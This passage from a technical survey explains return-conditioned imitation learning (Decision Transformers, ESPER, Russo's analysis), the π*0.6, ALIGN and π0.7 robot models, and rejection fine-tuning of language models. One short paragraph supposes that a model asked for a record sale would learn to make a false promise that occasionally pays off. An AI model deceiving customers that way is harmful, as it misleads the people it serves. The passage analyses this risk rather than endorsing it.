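|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Biased | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noisy | Correct | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Precise | Biased | 0.85 | 1.14 |
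| Precise | Correct | 1.01 | 0.98 |

ILEED did worse than the best demonstrator only when the rewards were biased, as we would expect if it wrongly treats different goals as noise. On the easier pole-balancing task, the two methods performed equally well in two of the four cases.

IRLEED's likelihood can't identify the shared reward on its own. It depends only on the product β(i) · (r + ε(i)), so changing r and adjusting everyone's bias to compensate leaves the fit unchanged. The fit is the same whether the tenth driver is biased towards safety or the other nine are biased towards speed. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovery of the true reward. In their grid-world tests, they estimated the biases only after the shared reward had converged, which probably keeps that reward close to a compromise among the demonstrators. They had also drawn the biases at random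 around zero, so a compromise was roughly correct. If most real demonstrators share a bias, IRLEED would tend to include it in the shared reward.

IRLEED can also mistake an error for a preference. If the tenth driver wanted to arrive quickly but wrongly believed the motorway was closed, IRLEED could infer that she preferred quiet roads.

Another option is to sort people by goal before comparing their skill. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, treats differences in goals and quality as separate problems. One of its methods, tested on records from tutoring software and hospitals, groups demonstrations by the reward function they seem to follow and learns a separate policy for each group. Another adds rankings of the demonstrations' quality. Including poor demonstrations made the results worse without these rankings but improved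 them with the rankings. The rankings have to suit the goals of the people they compare. For example, a ranking by test scores would put a student who mainly wants to finish quickly below one who wants to learn, however good each is at achieving their goal.

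## Decision Transformers: asking for a high return

Many recordings include a score for the attempt but no information about the demonstrator. For example, a video game ends with a number of points, and a simulator can measure how far a robot walks before it falls. Such a score, called the return, also fixes the goal in advance. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, conditions on the return, much as Maia-2 conditions on a rating. The user then asks for a high return.

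The idea dates from 2019, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down reinforcement learning". Most reinforcement learning tries to work out which actions bring the most reward. In Schmidhuber's method, the desired reward is an input and the model predicts the action. Kumar, Peng and Levine developed a closely related method at the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They reasoned that even a mediocre attempt is a good example of how to get a mediocre score. A model that is given the score can therefore learn from every attempt.

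Kumar and colleagues' program gathers its own data. It chooses a target near the best results it has achieved so far, attempts the task with that target as its input, and records the return it earns. It then trains on its recent attempts, using the actual returns as labels, and repeats the process with an updated target. On four standard control tasks, the program did better when its input was the advantage of each action rather than the return. On one of them, landing a simulated spacecraft, the advantage version scored 238, while Schmidhuber had reported about 150. When Kumar and colleagues allowed no practice and trained only on recordings of a half-trained policy, the return version did about as well as plain cloning.

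The Decision Transformer also learns from a fixed set of recordings. It predicts the next action from the situations and actions so far and the return still to be collected at each point. If the user asks for 10 points and the first few moves earn 3, the request for the rest of the attempt drops to 7. In a passage that Russo quotes, Chen and colleagues wrote that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

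The Decision Transformer did well on the usual tests, simulated walking and Atari games. But in *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out that these tests involve little or no chance. If a sequence of actions earned a high score once, repeating it will earn that score again. When chance plays a larger part, a high return may be due only to luck.

### A lottery in the training data

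Suppose a task has two actions. The safe one always gives a return of 1. The other is a lottery that gives a return of 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 0.5. The data contain 1,000 attempts at each action, and of the lottery attempts, about 50 have a return of 10 and about 950 have a return of 0.

A model asked for a return of 10 always chooses the lottery, because everyone who earned 10 played it. If asked for at least 1, the model imitates the 1,000 safe attempts and the 50 winning tickets, so it plays the lottery 50 / 1,050 = 4.8 percent of the time. Weighting attempts in proportion to their return gives the safe attempts a total weight of 1,000 and the winning tickets a total of 500, so the model plays the lottery a third of the time.

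| Method | Plays the lottery | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 50% | 0.75 |
| Weighting by return | 33% | 0.83 |
| Asking for at least 1 | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| Asking for exactly 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Asking for 10 | 100% | 0.50 |

Asking for the highest return gives the worst result, worse even than plain cloning. The model correctly predicts what people who earned 10 had done, but the user wanted to know what would earn the most. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same. Making the lottery rare would not help either, because a request for 10 would still select it every time even if only one attempt in a thousand were a lottery ticket.

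Weighting can fail in the same way if the weights rise steeply with the return of a single attempt. With weights of exp(return / β) and β = 1, a winning ticket counts about 8,000 times as much as a safe attempt, and the model plays the lottery 99.8 percent of the time. If the weights instead depend on each action's average return, which averages out luck, the model plays the lottery 38 percent of the time.

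One attraction of conditioning on the advantage, as the robot model π*0.6 does, is that the advantage is by definition an average, so luck cancels out. An estimate of it can still include luck. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the reward they had expected from the reward an attempt earned, so buying a winning lottery ticket would still have looked like an excellent decision.

### Tests with real chance in them

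Paster and colleagues built three tests in which chance matters. The simplest offers one safe action, which pays 1, and two gambles, which lose 2.5 and 5 on average. The milder gamble nevertheless pays 1 half the time. The training data came from a policy that chose among the three actions at random, so a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 were lucky gambles. An ideal model asked for 1 should therefore gamble a third of the time and average

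2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

In the experiment, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with the most favourable requested return the researchers could find. Conservative Q-Learning, a conventional method that estimates the value of each action, found the safe action and scored 1.

The second test was the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that played perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player, and the other half came from a player who only dropped pieces in that column. A model that imitates winners learns partly from the second player's lucky wins. It is unclear how much this hurt the Decision Transformer, because Paster and colleagues give its average score as 0.8 in a table but as no more than 0.2 in their text, where 1 means winning every game and −1 means losing every game.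 A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure better.

The third test was a short version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a tile worth 128. The Decision Transformer won 57 percent of its games and Conservative Q-Learning won 70 percent. Increasing the data from about 250,000 frames to 5 million did not improve the return-conditioned model, which is what we would expect from the lottery example. Each of these averages comes from only three training runs, but the gap in the gambling test is far too large to be explained by random variation between runs.

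Inverse reinforcement learning can make a similar mistake. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reports that many such methods assume a demonstrator can reliably follow any high-reward path, as if the demonstrator controlled chance. Its test for this flaw has a safe route that reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, and a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and gives a reward of −100 the other half. A method with the flaw may infer that the reward favours the shortcut because its best outcome is so good.

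### Asking only for what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which replaces each attempt's return with the average return of attempts that behaved the same way. In the lottery example, all 1,000 tickets, including the winning ones, would get the label 0.5, and the safe attempts would keep the label 1. The highest label would then be 1, and asking for that return would select the safe action.

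In a longer task, no two attempts are alike, so ESPER has to learn which ones to group together. It trains one network to sort attempts into groups and a second to predict what the environment will do next, given the group. Training rewards the first network for groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes it for groups that help predict the environment. A group such as "bought a ticket" is therefore acceptable, but "bought a ticket and won" is not, because it reveals the result of the draw. ESPER then labels every attempt with its group's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels. It scored 1.0 on the gambling test, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at 2048.

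Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind can reliably deliver what the user asks for if and only if learning that the goal was reached would not change the odds of what the environment does next. A return of 10 fails this condition, since tickets win 5 percent of the time in general but 100 percent of the time among attempts that earned 10. Yang and colleagues found an error in the first version of the proof, and the corrected version requires a model that remembers the whole attempt so far.

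*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) develops the same idea further. Its model receives a learned summary of how the rest of an attempt went. The summary may describe the agent's later actions, but training penalises it for revealing anything about later rewards or events that the past and the current action did not already determine. In use, the program generates many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and gives the model the one with the highest estimate.

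This avoids two limitations that Yang and colleagues see in ESPER. ESPER corrects for chance in what happens next, but not for chance in the reward. It also conditions on a number, so two very different behaviors with the same average return get the same label, and the model may blend them. If half the successful drivers take the tunnel and half take the bridge, a model that switches between the two routes at every junction may reach neither.

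In one test, Yang and colleagues made the better of two options rare. In the most extreme setting, the better option succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the data, while the worse option succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the rest. Each option then supplies the same number of successes, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, so a model conditioned on success chooses each one half the time and succeeds half the time. The new method came close to the best possible rate of 90 percent.

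Another experiment used a character crossing a frozen lake, where it sometimes slips sideways. When 30 percent of the recorded actions were random, the new method and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. At 70 percent, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain cloning, while the new method still learned a reasonable policy.

Both repairs depend on learning to separate the effects of actions from those of chance. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail where a model cannot predict the environment well, and that its results depend on its settings and on how the grouping happens to turn out. Yang and colleagues assume perfect training in proving their guarantee. Neither method is needed in environments without chance, where ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

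### What imitating successes optimises

Russo's analysis is more reassuring. It covers attempts that either succeed or fail, and a policy that imitates only the successful ones. By Bayes' rule, such a policy changes the probability of each action as follows:

new p(action) = old p(action) × (success rate of action / average success rate)

Here the old policy is the one that produced the data. If an action succeeds twice as often as the average, the new policy takes it twice as often as the old policy did. Russo proves that this rule is the exact solution to an optimisation problem, although people who use the rule usually haven't formulated one.

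The problem belongs to a family known as trust-region methods. These look for the largest improvement in a policy subject to a limit on how far the policy may move, because estimates of the improvement are reliable only near the old policy. The measure of improvement is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, in the situations that the old policy reaches. The measure of movement is the chi-squared divergence:

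χ² = Σ (new p − old p)² / old p

where the sum runs over the actions. The limit on χ² comes from the data. For a single decision, it is the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates, which means their standard deviation divided by their mean, squared. Over a longer task, Russo adds up both sides of the limit across situations, giving more weight to those that successful attempts visit often.

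The relative improvement equals the covariance between the relative change in an action's probability and the action's relative advantage. For a given amount of change in the policy, this covariance is largest when the two are proportional. Imitating successes makes them equal, since an action that succeeds 20 percent more often than average becomes 20 percent more probable.

The relative improvement, the movement and the squared coefficient of variation are therefore all the same number. We can check this with the lottery. If we count an attempt as a success with probability return/10, we turn the payoffs into successes and failures without changing which action is better. A winning ticket is then always a success. The safe action succeeds 10 percent of the time and the lottery 5 percent, for an average of 7.5 percent.

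- The new policy takes the safe action with probability 0.5 × 10 / 7.5 = 2/3 and plays the lottery with probability 1/3, as in weighting by return.
- Its success rate is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 5 = 8.33 percent, which is higher than 7.5 percent by a ninth.
- The success rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a mean of 7.5, and (2.5 / 7.5)² = 1/9.
- The movement is (1/6)² / 0.5 + (1/6)² / 0.5 = 1/9.

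A square cannot be negative, so exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. Russo proves that this also holds for tasks with many steps, where the gain in each situation is at least as large as the formula gives. When the method fails, it is because it hardly changes anything. In his example of two nearly equal options, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1 percent of the gain from always choosing the better option.

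The chi-squared limit is especially strict about rare actions because it divides by the old probability. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in 10,000 decisions. With a limit of 1 on χ², a new policy could raise that action's probability to about 1 percent. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of policy change in reinforcement learning, would allow about 15 percent. Imitating successes therefore keeps the policy close to what the demonstrators did, which is safe when rare actions are dangerous but slows improvement when a rare action is the best one.

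A designer would normally have to run a policy and score the results to find out how much it has improved. Russo suggests instead comparing the old and new policies' probabilities on recorded successful attempts, since by the identity the size of the change equals the estimated improvement. He leaves open how well this works in large-scale training. Most of his results concern exact imitation with unlimited data, so they do not cover the errors of a real network.

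One of his results does cover imperfect imitation. It bounds the loss in performance by the error in predicting the successful actions, multiplied by a factor for luck. The factor is needed because successful attempts pass through situations that arose by luck, which a policy can't reproduce by copying the actions. The factor disappears when a language model generates text, because the next situation is always the text so far plus the word the model just added.

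### Choosing what counts as success

The theorem guarantees more of whatever the designer counts as success, which may not be the average payoff. It is therefore consistent with the lottery, where asking for 10 lowered the average payoff from 0.75 to 0.5. The next table applies the theorem to three definitions of success.

| Definition of success | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change in average payoff |
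|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of return/10 | 7.5% | 8.3% | +0.08 |
| Return of at least 1 | 52.5% | 95.5% | +0.23 |
| Return of 10 | 2.5% | 5.0% | −0.25 |

Conditioning on a return of 10 doubled the chance of earning 10, as the theorem requires. The user still lost money because a higher chance of earning 10 can come with a lower average payoff.

Russo gives a formula for the effect of such a stand-in. Compared with the faithful definition in the first row, the gain in the true objective changes by the factor

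(coefficient of variation of the stand-in / that of the faithful definition) × correlation

where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions. A return of at least 1 separates the two actions 2.7 times as sharply as the faithful definition and ranks them in the same order, so the gain is 2.7 times as large. A return of 10 separates them 3 times as sharply but ranks them in the opposite order, so the gain becomes a loss 3 times as large. A stricter standard can therefore speed up improvement in either direction.

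With only two actions, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Russo's simulation with one reliable option and 99 volatile ones shows a gradual change. The volatile options tend to return either very little or nearly 1. If, for simplicity, those 99 are treated as identical, with average volatility, one round of imitation under the faithful definition raises the reliable option's share of choices from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to 3 percent instead, because the reliable option passes 92 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5 percent of the time and each of the others 6.4 percent, so its share falls to about a quarter of 1 percent.

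Even with the good threshold, the policy chooses the best option only 3 percent of the time, which seems low for a method that is supposed to output optimal actions. But a designer can run the new policy, collect its successes and imitate those. With the threshold at 0.8, each round roughly triples the odds of choosing the reliable option, and after five rounds the policy would choose it about three quarters of the time. Russo shows that if the designer collects new data after every small update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. He adds that progress could stall if the policy stops trying some actions.

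The pessimistic papers and Russo's thus partly address different questions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return conditioning is guaranteed to find the best policy only in a nearly deterministic environment. Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ask whether a model achieves the return it is given, while Russo asks whether it does better than its data. In the test where the good option was rare, plain cloning would succeed 18 percent of the time, imitating successes raises this to 50 percent, and the best policy reaches 90 percent. Yang and colleagues call the 50 percent result highly suboptimal, but by Russo's standard it is a large improvement. Asking for a return of 1 in the gambling test is also a large improvement by that standard, since it should lose only 0.17 on average, while choosing at random loses about 2.2.

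The remaining case in which return conditioning does real harm is when a user asks for the highest return in the data and chance affects the outcome. The highest return is then also the one that contains the most luck. Users are most likely to cause this case because anyone who can choose the target return will be tempted to choose the highest.

### The return as a measure of boldness

Asking for a high return also affects how much risk the model takes, and whether it takes more or less can depend on how high the requested return is. In the lottery data, half the attempts are gambles. Weighting attempts by return lowers that share to a third, because gambles earn less on average and so the covariance between gambling and return is negative. If only a return of 10 counts, winning tickets get a weight of 1 and all other attempts get 0. The covariance between gambling and weight is then positive,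 and every remaining attempt is a gamble. A designer who had checked the average returns of bold and cautious demonstrators would have expected the model to be more cautious.

The same reasoning applies to any conduct that usually fails but occasionally brings a very high return. Suppose a few salespeople make a false promise that most customers see through, but that wins a huge order when a customer believes it. They could sell less on average than their honest colleagues and still make all the record sales. A model asked for a record sale would then make the false promise. This is an inference from the lottery, since none of these experiments measured honesty.

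People face a similar problem in online trading. Copy-trading platforms such as eToro rank investors by measures such as recent returns and let users automatically copy an investor's trades with their own money. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, found that the top 5 percent of copied investors accounted for between 61 and 93 percent of all copying relationships on the four platforms they examined.

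A laboratory experiment with 176 participants in Heidelberg tested whether this makes people take more risk. Participants first chose among four simple lotteries, which measured their taste for risk. They then chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it, over at most 40 periods. The safest asset kept a constant price of 100. The riskiest rose by 10 percent or fell by 3 percent in each period with equal chances, but it also had a 4 percent chance per period of crashing permanently to 50.

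The riskiest asset resembles the lottery in the earlier example. It has only a 20 percent chance of surviving all 40 periods, and holding it to the end would pay about 118 on average, compared with about 122 and 126 for the two assets of intermediate risk. But when it does survive, its price can reach levels that the others almost never do, so these cases tend to top any ranking by profit. Participants knew these odds and could simulate the assets as often as they liked.

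Everyone made the investment decision twice. Before the second round, 80 people received no new information. Another 48 saw a ranking of those 80 people's first-round profits, with the asset each had chosen. The last 48 saw the same ranking and could press a button to copy someone on it and receive whatever that person had earned in the second round.

| Group | Chose the riskiest asset, round 1 | Round 2 |
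|---|---|---|
| No information | 15% | 33% |
| Ranking | 23% | 48% |
| Ranking and copy button | 31% | 65% |

The last figure includes people who copied somebody whose first-round choice was the riskiest asset. Of the 17 people who used the button, 15 did this, and 12 copied the top-ranked person. By contrast, only 3 of the 176 participants had chosen the riskiest simple lottery, which Apesteguia and colleagues had designed to predict a preference for the riskiest asset.

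The first-round figures, which draw on the counts in Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer's *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019), weaken the comparison somewhat because the three groups already differed before anyone had seen a ranking. From their own starting points, the groups rose by 18, 25 and 33 percentage points. The order is the same, but the differences from the group without information are only about half as large as in the second-round figures alone.

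People who were more risk-averse in the simple lotteries were more likely to copy, although the evidence is weak in two of the three statistical models. They may have hoped that a successful investor would make a sensible decision for them. Of the participants with the copy button, 29 percent looked only at the top five results, compared with 4 percent of those who had the ranking alone. These participants never saw the people who had been ruined by investing in the same asset.

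The group with the copy button had the highest average payoff. The person at the top of the ranking, whom most copiers had chosen, unexpectedly switched to the second-safest asset in the second round and did well with it. Apesteguia and colleagues do not count this in favour of copying, because the result was lucky and does not show that the decision was good.

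## π*0.6: a robot model told which actions were good

A return is a crude way to judge a robot because it describes a whole attempt. Folding a shirt takes thousands of joint commands, and a successful attempt may still include a dropped sleeve. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, published a method that judges each stretch of movement separately. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call it RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning.

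The company's robot models take camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produce 50 joint commands per second. π*0.6 is a version of the earlier model π0.6 with one extra input that labels each recorded action as good or bad.

### From a success label to a line of text

RECAP starts with the robot attempting a task. People rate each attempt on several measures of quality, and the team combines the ratings into a single label, success or failure. The label determines the reward:

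reward = −1 for every step before the end

reward = 0 at the end of a successful attempt

reward = −C at the end of a failed attempt

where C is a large constant. At any point in a successful attempt, the return still to come is therefore minus the number of steps left.

The team then trains a second network, the value model, to predict this return from the images and the instruction. In effect, it predicts how much longer the robot needs, with failure counting as a very long time. The advantage of an action compares two of these predictions:

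advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + predicted return after them − predicted return now

Suppose the value model predicts that a half-folded shirt needs another 1,000 steps. If the prediction falls to 920 after 50 steps, which take about one second, the advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −50 − 1,100 + 1,000 = −150.

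Finally, a program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's text input. The policy trains on all the actions by ordinary supervised learning, and when it is used, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". This is conditioning, as with Maia's ratings, but the label has only two values, and each moment is scored separately.

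The team first labelled tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. For each test task, they then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, all marked positive, and let the robot practise. After each round, they updated the value model and the labels, and retrained the policy from the pre-trained version to keep it from drifting.

The threshold determines what share of actions is labelled positive. The main text of *π*0.6* sets it at the 30th percentile of the value model's predictions, which could be read as making most actions positive. According to the appendix, however, about 30 percent of actions were positive in pre-training, and in fine-tuning the share was usually about 40 percent of actions in the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it was only about 10 percent. The policy was already reliable at this task thanks to good demonstrations, but it was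 slow, so the stricter threshold selected mainly for speed.

### How much luck remains

A return credits each action with everything that happened after it, including luck, so a Decision Transformer can end up imitating actions that succeeded by chance. In fine-tuning, RECAP judges an action by what happens in the next second and a prediction of how the rest of the attempt will go. If the robot grips a shirt badly and the shirt happens to fall into a neat fold ten seconds later, the bad grip gets no credit for the fold. Luck within that second still counts, for example when two sheets of cardboard that usually stick together separate easily.

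The advantage estimate used in pre-training removes less of the effect of luck. It is the actual return from the rest of the attempt minus the predicted return, so a clumsy grip early in a lucky attempt can get a positive advantage. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is noisier, but they use it because it needs only one prediction per action, and they report that it works well with large amounts of varied data.

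Errors in the value model can also let luck affect the advantages again. If the half-folded shirt really needed another 1,000 steps when the model predicted 920, the robot had wasted a second, and the true advantage was −50 instead of 30. Such errors are most likely in unusual situations, where a few lucky or unlucky recordings determine the prediction. The value model also learns from a mixture of human demonstrations and robot attempts, so it may overestimate the value of positions that people can recover from but the robot cannot.

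A value model that had memorised every recording would predict the exact time remaining, so every advantage would be zero. To prevent this overfitting, the team also trains the value model on some images and text from the web.

### Laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The robot had 200 seconds to fold and stack a T-shirt or shorts, 500 seconds for a button-up shirt, 200 seconds to make a double espresso with a commercial machine, and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box in a factory.

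Practice with RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the button-up shirts and the espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. The final model succeeded about 90 percent of the time or more on every task except the button-up shirts. In longer trials, it made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

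The gains came from fairly little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50 percent overall. The success rate passed 90 percent after the first round, so the second mainly made the robot faster. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Its throughput fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second.

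The researchers also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same practice data on T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression achieved a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, requires the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a model that generates movements by gradually refining random noise. The researchers approximated this probability and had to keep policy updates very small to keep training stable. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP, and the researchers struggled to improve on the model trained on demonstrations with either one.

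Amin and colleagues argue that weighting wastes data because it nearly discards actions with low advantages, whereas conditioning also learns from those actions, labelled "negative". The data slightly favoured the other two methods, since it included attempts by policies that RECAP had already improved. But both methods started from π0.6, which was pre-trained without advantage labels, while RECAP started from π*0.6, so some of the gap may come from pre-training. The comparison also covered only one task, which is not enough to show that conditioning is generally better than weighting.

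### What counts as a good action

The reward depends only on whether the robot finishes and how long it takes. The constant C sets how much a failure counts relative to time. If a failure counted as much as 10,000 extra steps, a shortcut that saved 100 steps would be worthwhile as long as it caused no more than about one extra failure per 100 attempts.

Other aspects of the robot's behavior matter only if they take time or make the raters call the attempt a failure. Spilling coffee counts as a failure in the espresso test, so training discourages it. Straining a seam or swinging an arm close to a bystander would not be penalized if the raters ignored it. If careful movements tend to be slow, the label "positive" will unintentionally favor less careful ones.

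In an experiment with a single orange T-shirt, the robot almost stopped making a common mistake after practice in which that mistake counted as failure. The policy trained on demonstrations often folded the shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and they always started from a position that often led to the mistake. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt quickly and succeeded 97 percent of the time.

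The labels alone may not have removed it. According to the main text, the robot learned without any human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections for this experiment. People may therefore have shown the robot what to do with the collar.

RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever its calculated advantage, so even the actions in a clumsy correction count as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but note that even experts vary in quality and cannot fix subtle matters such as overall speed. The rule can also teach the model values that the reward leaves out. For example, if an operator slowed the arm down near somebody's hand, the model would learn the slower movement as a positive action even though it took longer.

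A user can also strengthen the label after training. The method, called classifier-free guidance, chooses actions in proportion to

p(action) · [p(action | positive) / p(action)]^β

where β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Suppose the model makes a fast movement 20 percent of the time without a label and 40 percent of the time with the label "positive". With β = 2, it makes that movement 64 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β push the policy to the edge of what it has learned and can produce "overly aggressive motions". They rely mainly on the threshold to make the policy selective and use β between about 1.5 and 2.5 where it helps.

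### ALIGN: better labels and a stronger input

The label can help only if it is accurate and affects the robot's movements. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) argues that methods like RECAP can fail both conditions. Subtracting one imperfect prediction from another can magnify the errors, and near the threshold a small error is enough to reverse the label. A label in the text input also passes through the language part of the model before reaching the part that generates movements, and its effect may be weak by then.

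ALIGN trains a classifier to choose the label directly from two camera frames. In training, a pair of frames is positive if the second comes more than 30 frames after the first in an ordinary demonstration. The classifier then labels new recordings by comparing frames 50 frames apart. The label enters every layer of the network that generates movements and changes how strongly each layer responds.

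Wang and colleagues tested this on stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. For each task they had 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately made mistakes and recovered. Each policy made 30 attempts.

| Training | Bowls stacked | Keys hung |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, ordinary demonstrations | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Plain cloning, all demonstrations | 15 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
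| π*0.6-style labels as text | 15 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| ALIGN's labels as text | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| ALIGN's labels in every layer | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The full method clearly beats the π*0.6-style version on bowls, but 30 attempts are too few to measure how much each change contributes. Wang and colleagues say that the results do not show that both changes help independently.

The π*0.6-style version labels the top 70 percent of actions positive, whereas Physical Intelligence's appendix gives shares between 10 and 40 percent for the original. ALIGN's classifier labeled only about 4 to 6 percent of the frames in its training sets negative. Some of ALIGN's advantage may therefore come from labeling fewer useful actions as bad, which a different threshold could also have achieved.

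A further test compared conditioning with filtering on the task of opening a wardrobe door. Plain cloning on all the demonstrations succeeded in 34 percent of 50 attempts. Discarding the 5.7 percent of frames that ALIGN's classifier labeled negative raised this to 76 percent, and the full method, which keeps the negative frames, reached 86 percent. Most of the gain came from identifying a small number of bad frames, and the last ten points could be chance. But keeping the negative frames may have made the robot faster, since successful attempts averaged 43 seconds with ALIGN and about 50 with the filtered policy.

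ALIGN's label has an even narrower meaning than RECAP's. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of local progress, not of an action's quality, so a pause to line up the key could look like a lack of progress even if it was useful.

### π0.7: separate inputs for speed and quality

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, was still the latest model that Physical Intelligence listed by name in October. It replaces the single advantage label with several labels that describe how the robot did the task. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain, one label gives the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Another gives its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and a third says whether the current segment contains a mistake. People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

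In use, the team asks the model for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length that only 15 percent of the recorded attempts at the task were shorter than. They chose this over the fastest recorded time to avoid the most extreme requests, where luck is likely to matter most. They sometimes strengthen the effect of these labels with guidance, using β between 1.3 and 2.2.

The labels allowed the team to train on failures, poor demonstrations and the attempts π*0.6 had made while practising. The resulting model roughly matched the success rates of the separate π*0.6 models trained for laundry, espresso and boxes. It also had higher throughput on button-up shirts and boxes. Removing either the labels or the robots' own attempts from training lowered performance on all these tasks.

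Another experiment tested whether labels make filtering unnecessary. Ai and colleagues ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then trained on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent, or on all of them. As they added worse demonstrations, the model kept improving if it was trained with labels, but could get worse without them. This supports conditioning more strongly than Yan and colleagues' results with quality tags, although it comes from one task and one group of models.

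Separate inputs for speed and quality also give a user more control. π*0.6 merges reliability and speed into one label, so a user who asks for "positive" actions is asking for both. With π0.7, a user could ask for careful work at a slower pace, provided the recordings contain enough slow, high-quality attempts. The team notes that faster attempts often have fewer mistakes, so such examples may be uncommon for some tasks. Quality is also still a single score, so a user cannot ask for gentle handling separately from neat results unless somebody has labelled gentle handling.

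## Fine-tuning language models on highly scored answers

A language model can write dozens of answers to one question in the minutes a robot needs for one attempt at a task, so its designers can use the model's own answers as demonstrations. In rejection fine-tuning, they sample several answers to each question, score them, and train the model to imitate the best. This is filtering, with the model's good answers replacing those of skilled demonstrators. When the score is either success or failure, Russo's theorem applies, so exact imitation of the selected answers cannot lower the success rate.

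The way to choose the best answers depends on the task. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare each final answer with the known solution and keep every answer that matches. For a request such as a poem, designers can score n answers with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Some systems simply show the user that answer. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the selected answers so that it learns to write similar ones on the first try.

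### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method in *STaR* to teach a model to reason in writing. They gave ten worked examples to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned the original model on it. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next batch of reasoning and answers, and they repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

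A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to its training data. For such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint before training. The final model answered 72.5 percent of new questions correctly. The original model scored about 37 percent when it was only given worked examples, and 60 percent when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned the same way, scored 73.0 percent.

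The method assumes that reasoning is better when it ends in a right answer than when it ends in a wrong one. But on a question with five answer options, a random guess passes the filter a fifth of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that poor reasoning gets through when the chance of guessing correctly is high.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta applied the idea to open-ended conversation, where there is usually no answer key. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers from the model. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, added others from public datasets and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In each round, its largest chat model generated several answers to every prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest reward score. The team used only this method for the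 early versions and later added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Meta's smaller models learned from the largest model's selected answers instead of their own, so they were copying a more skilled demonstrator. The largest model lost some abilities during training. Its third version, which learned only from samples of the second, was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. The team then added the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data, and says this fixed the problem.

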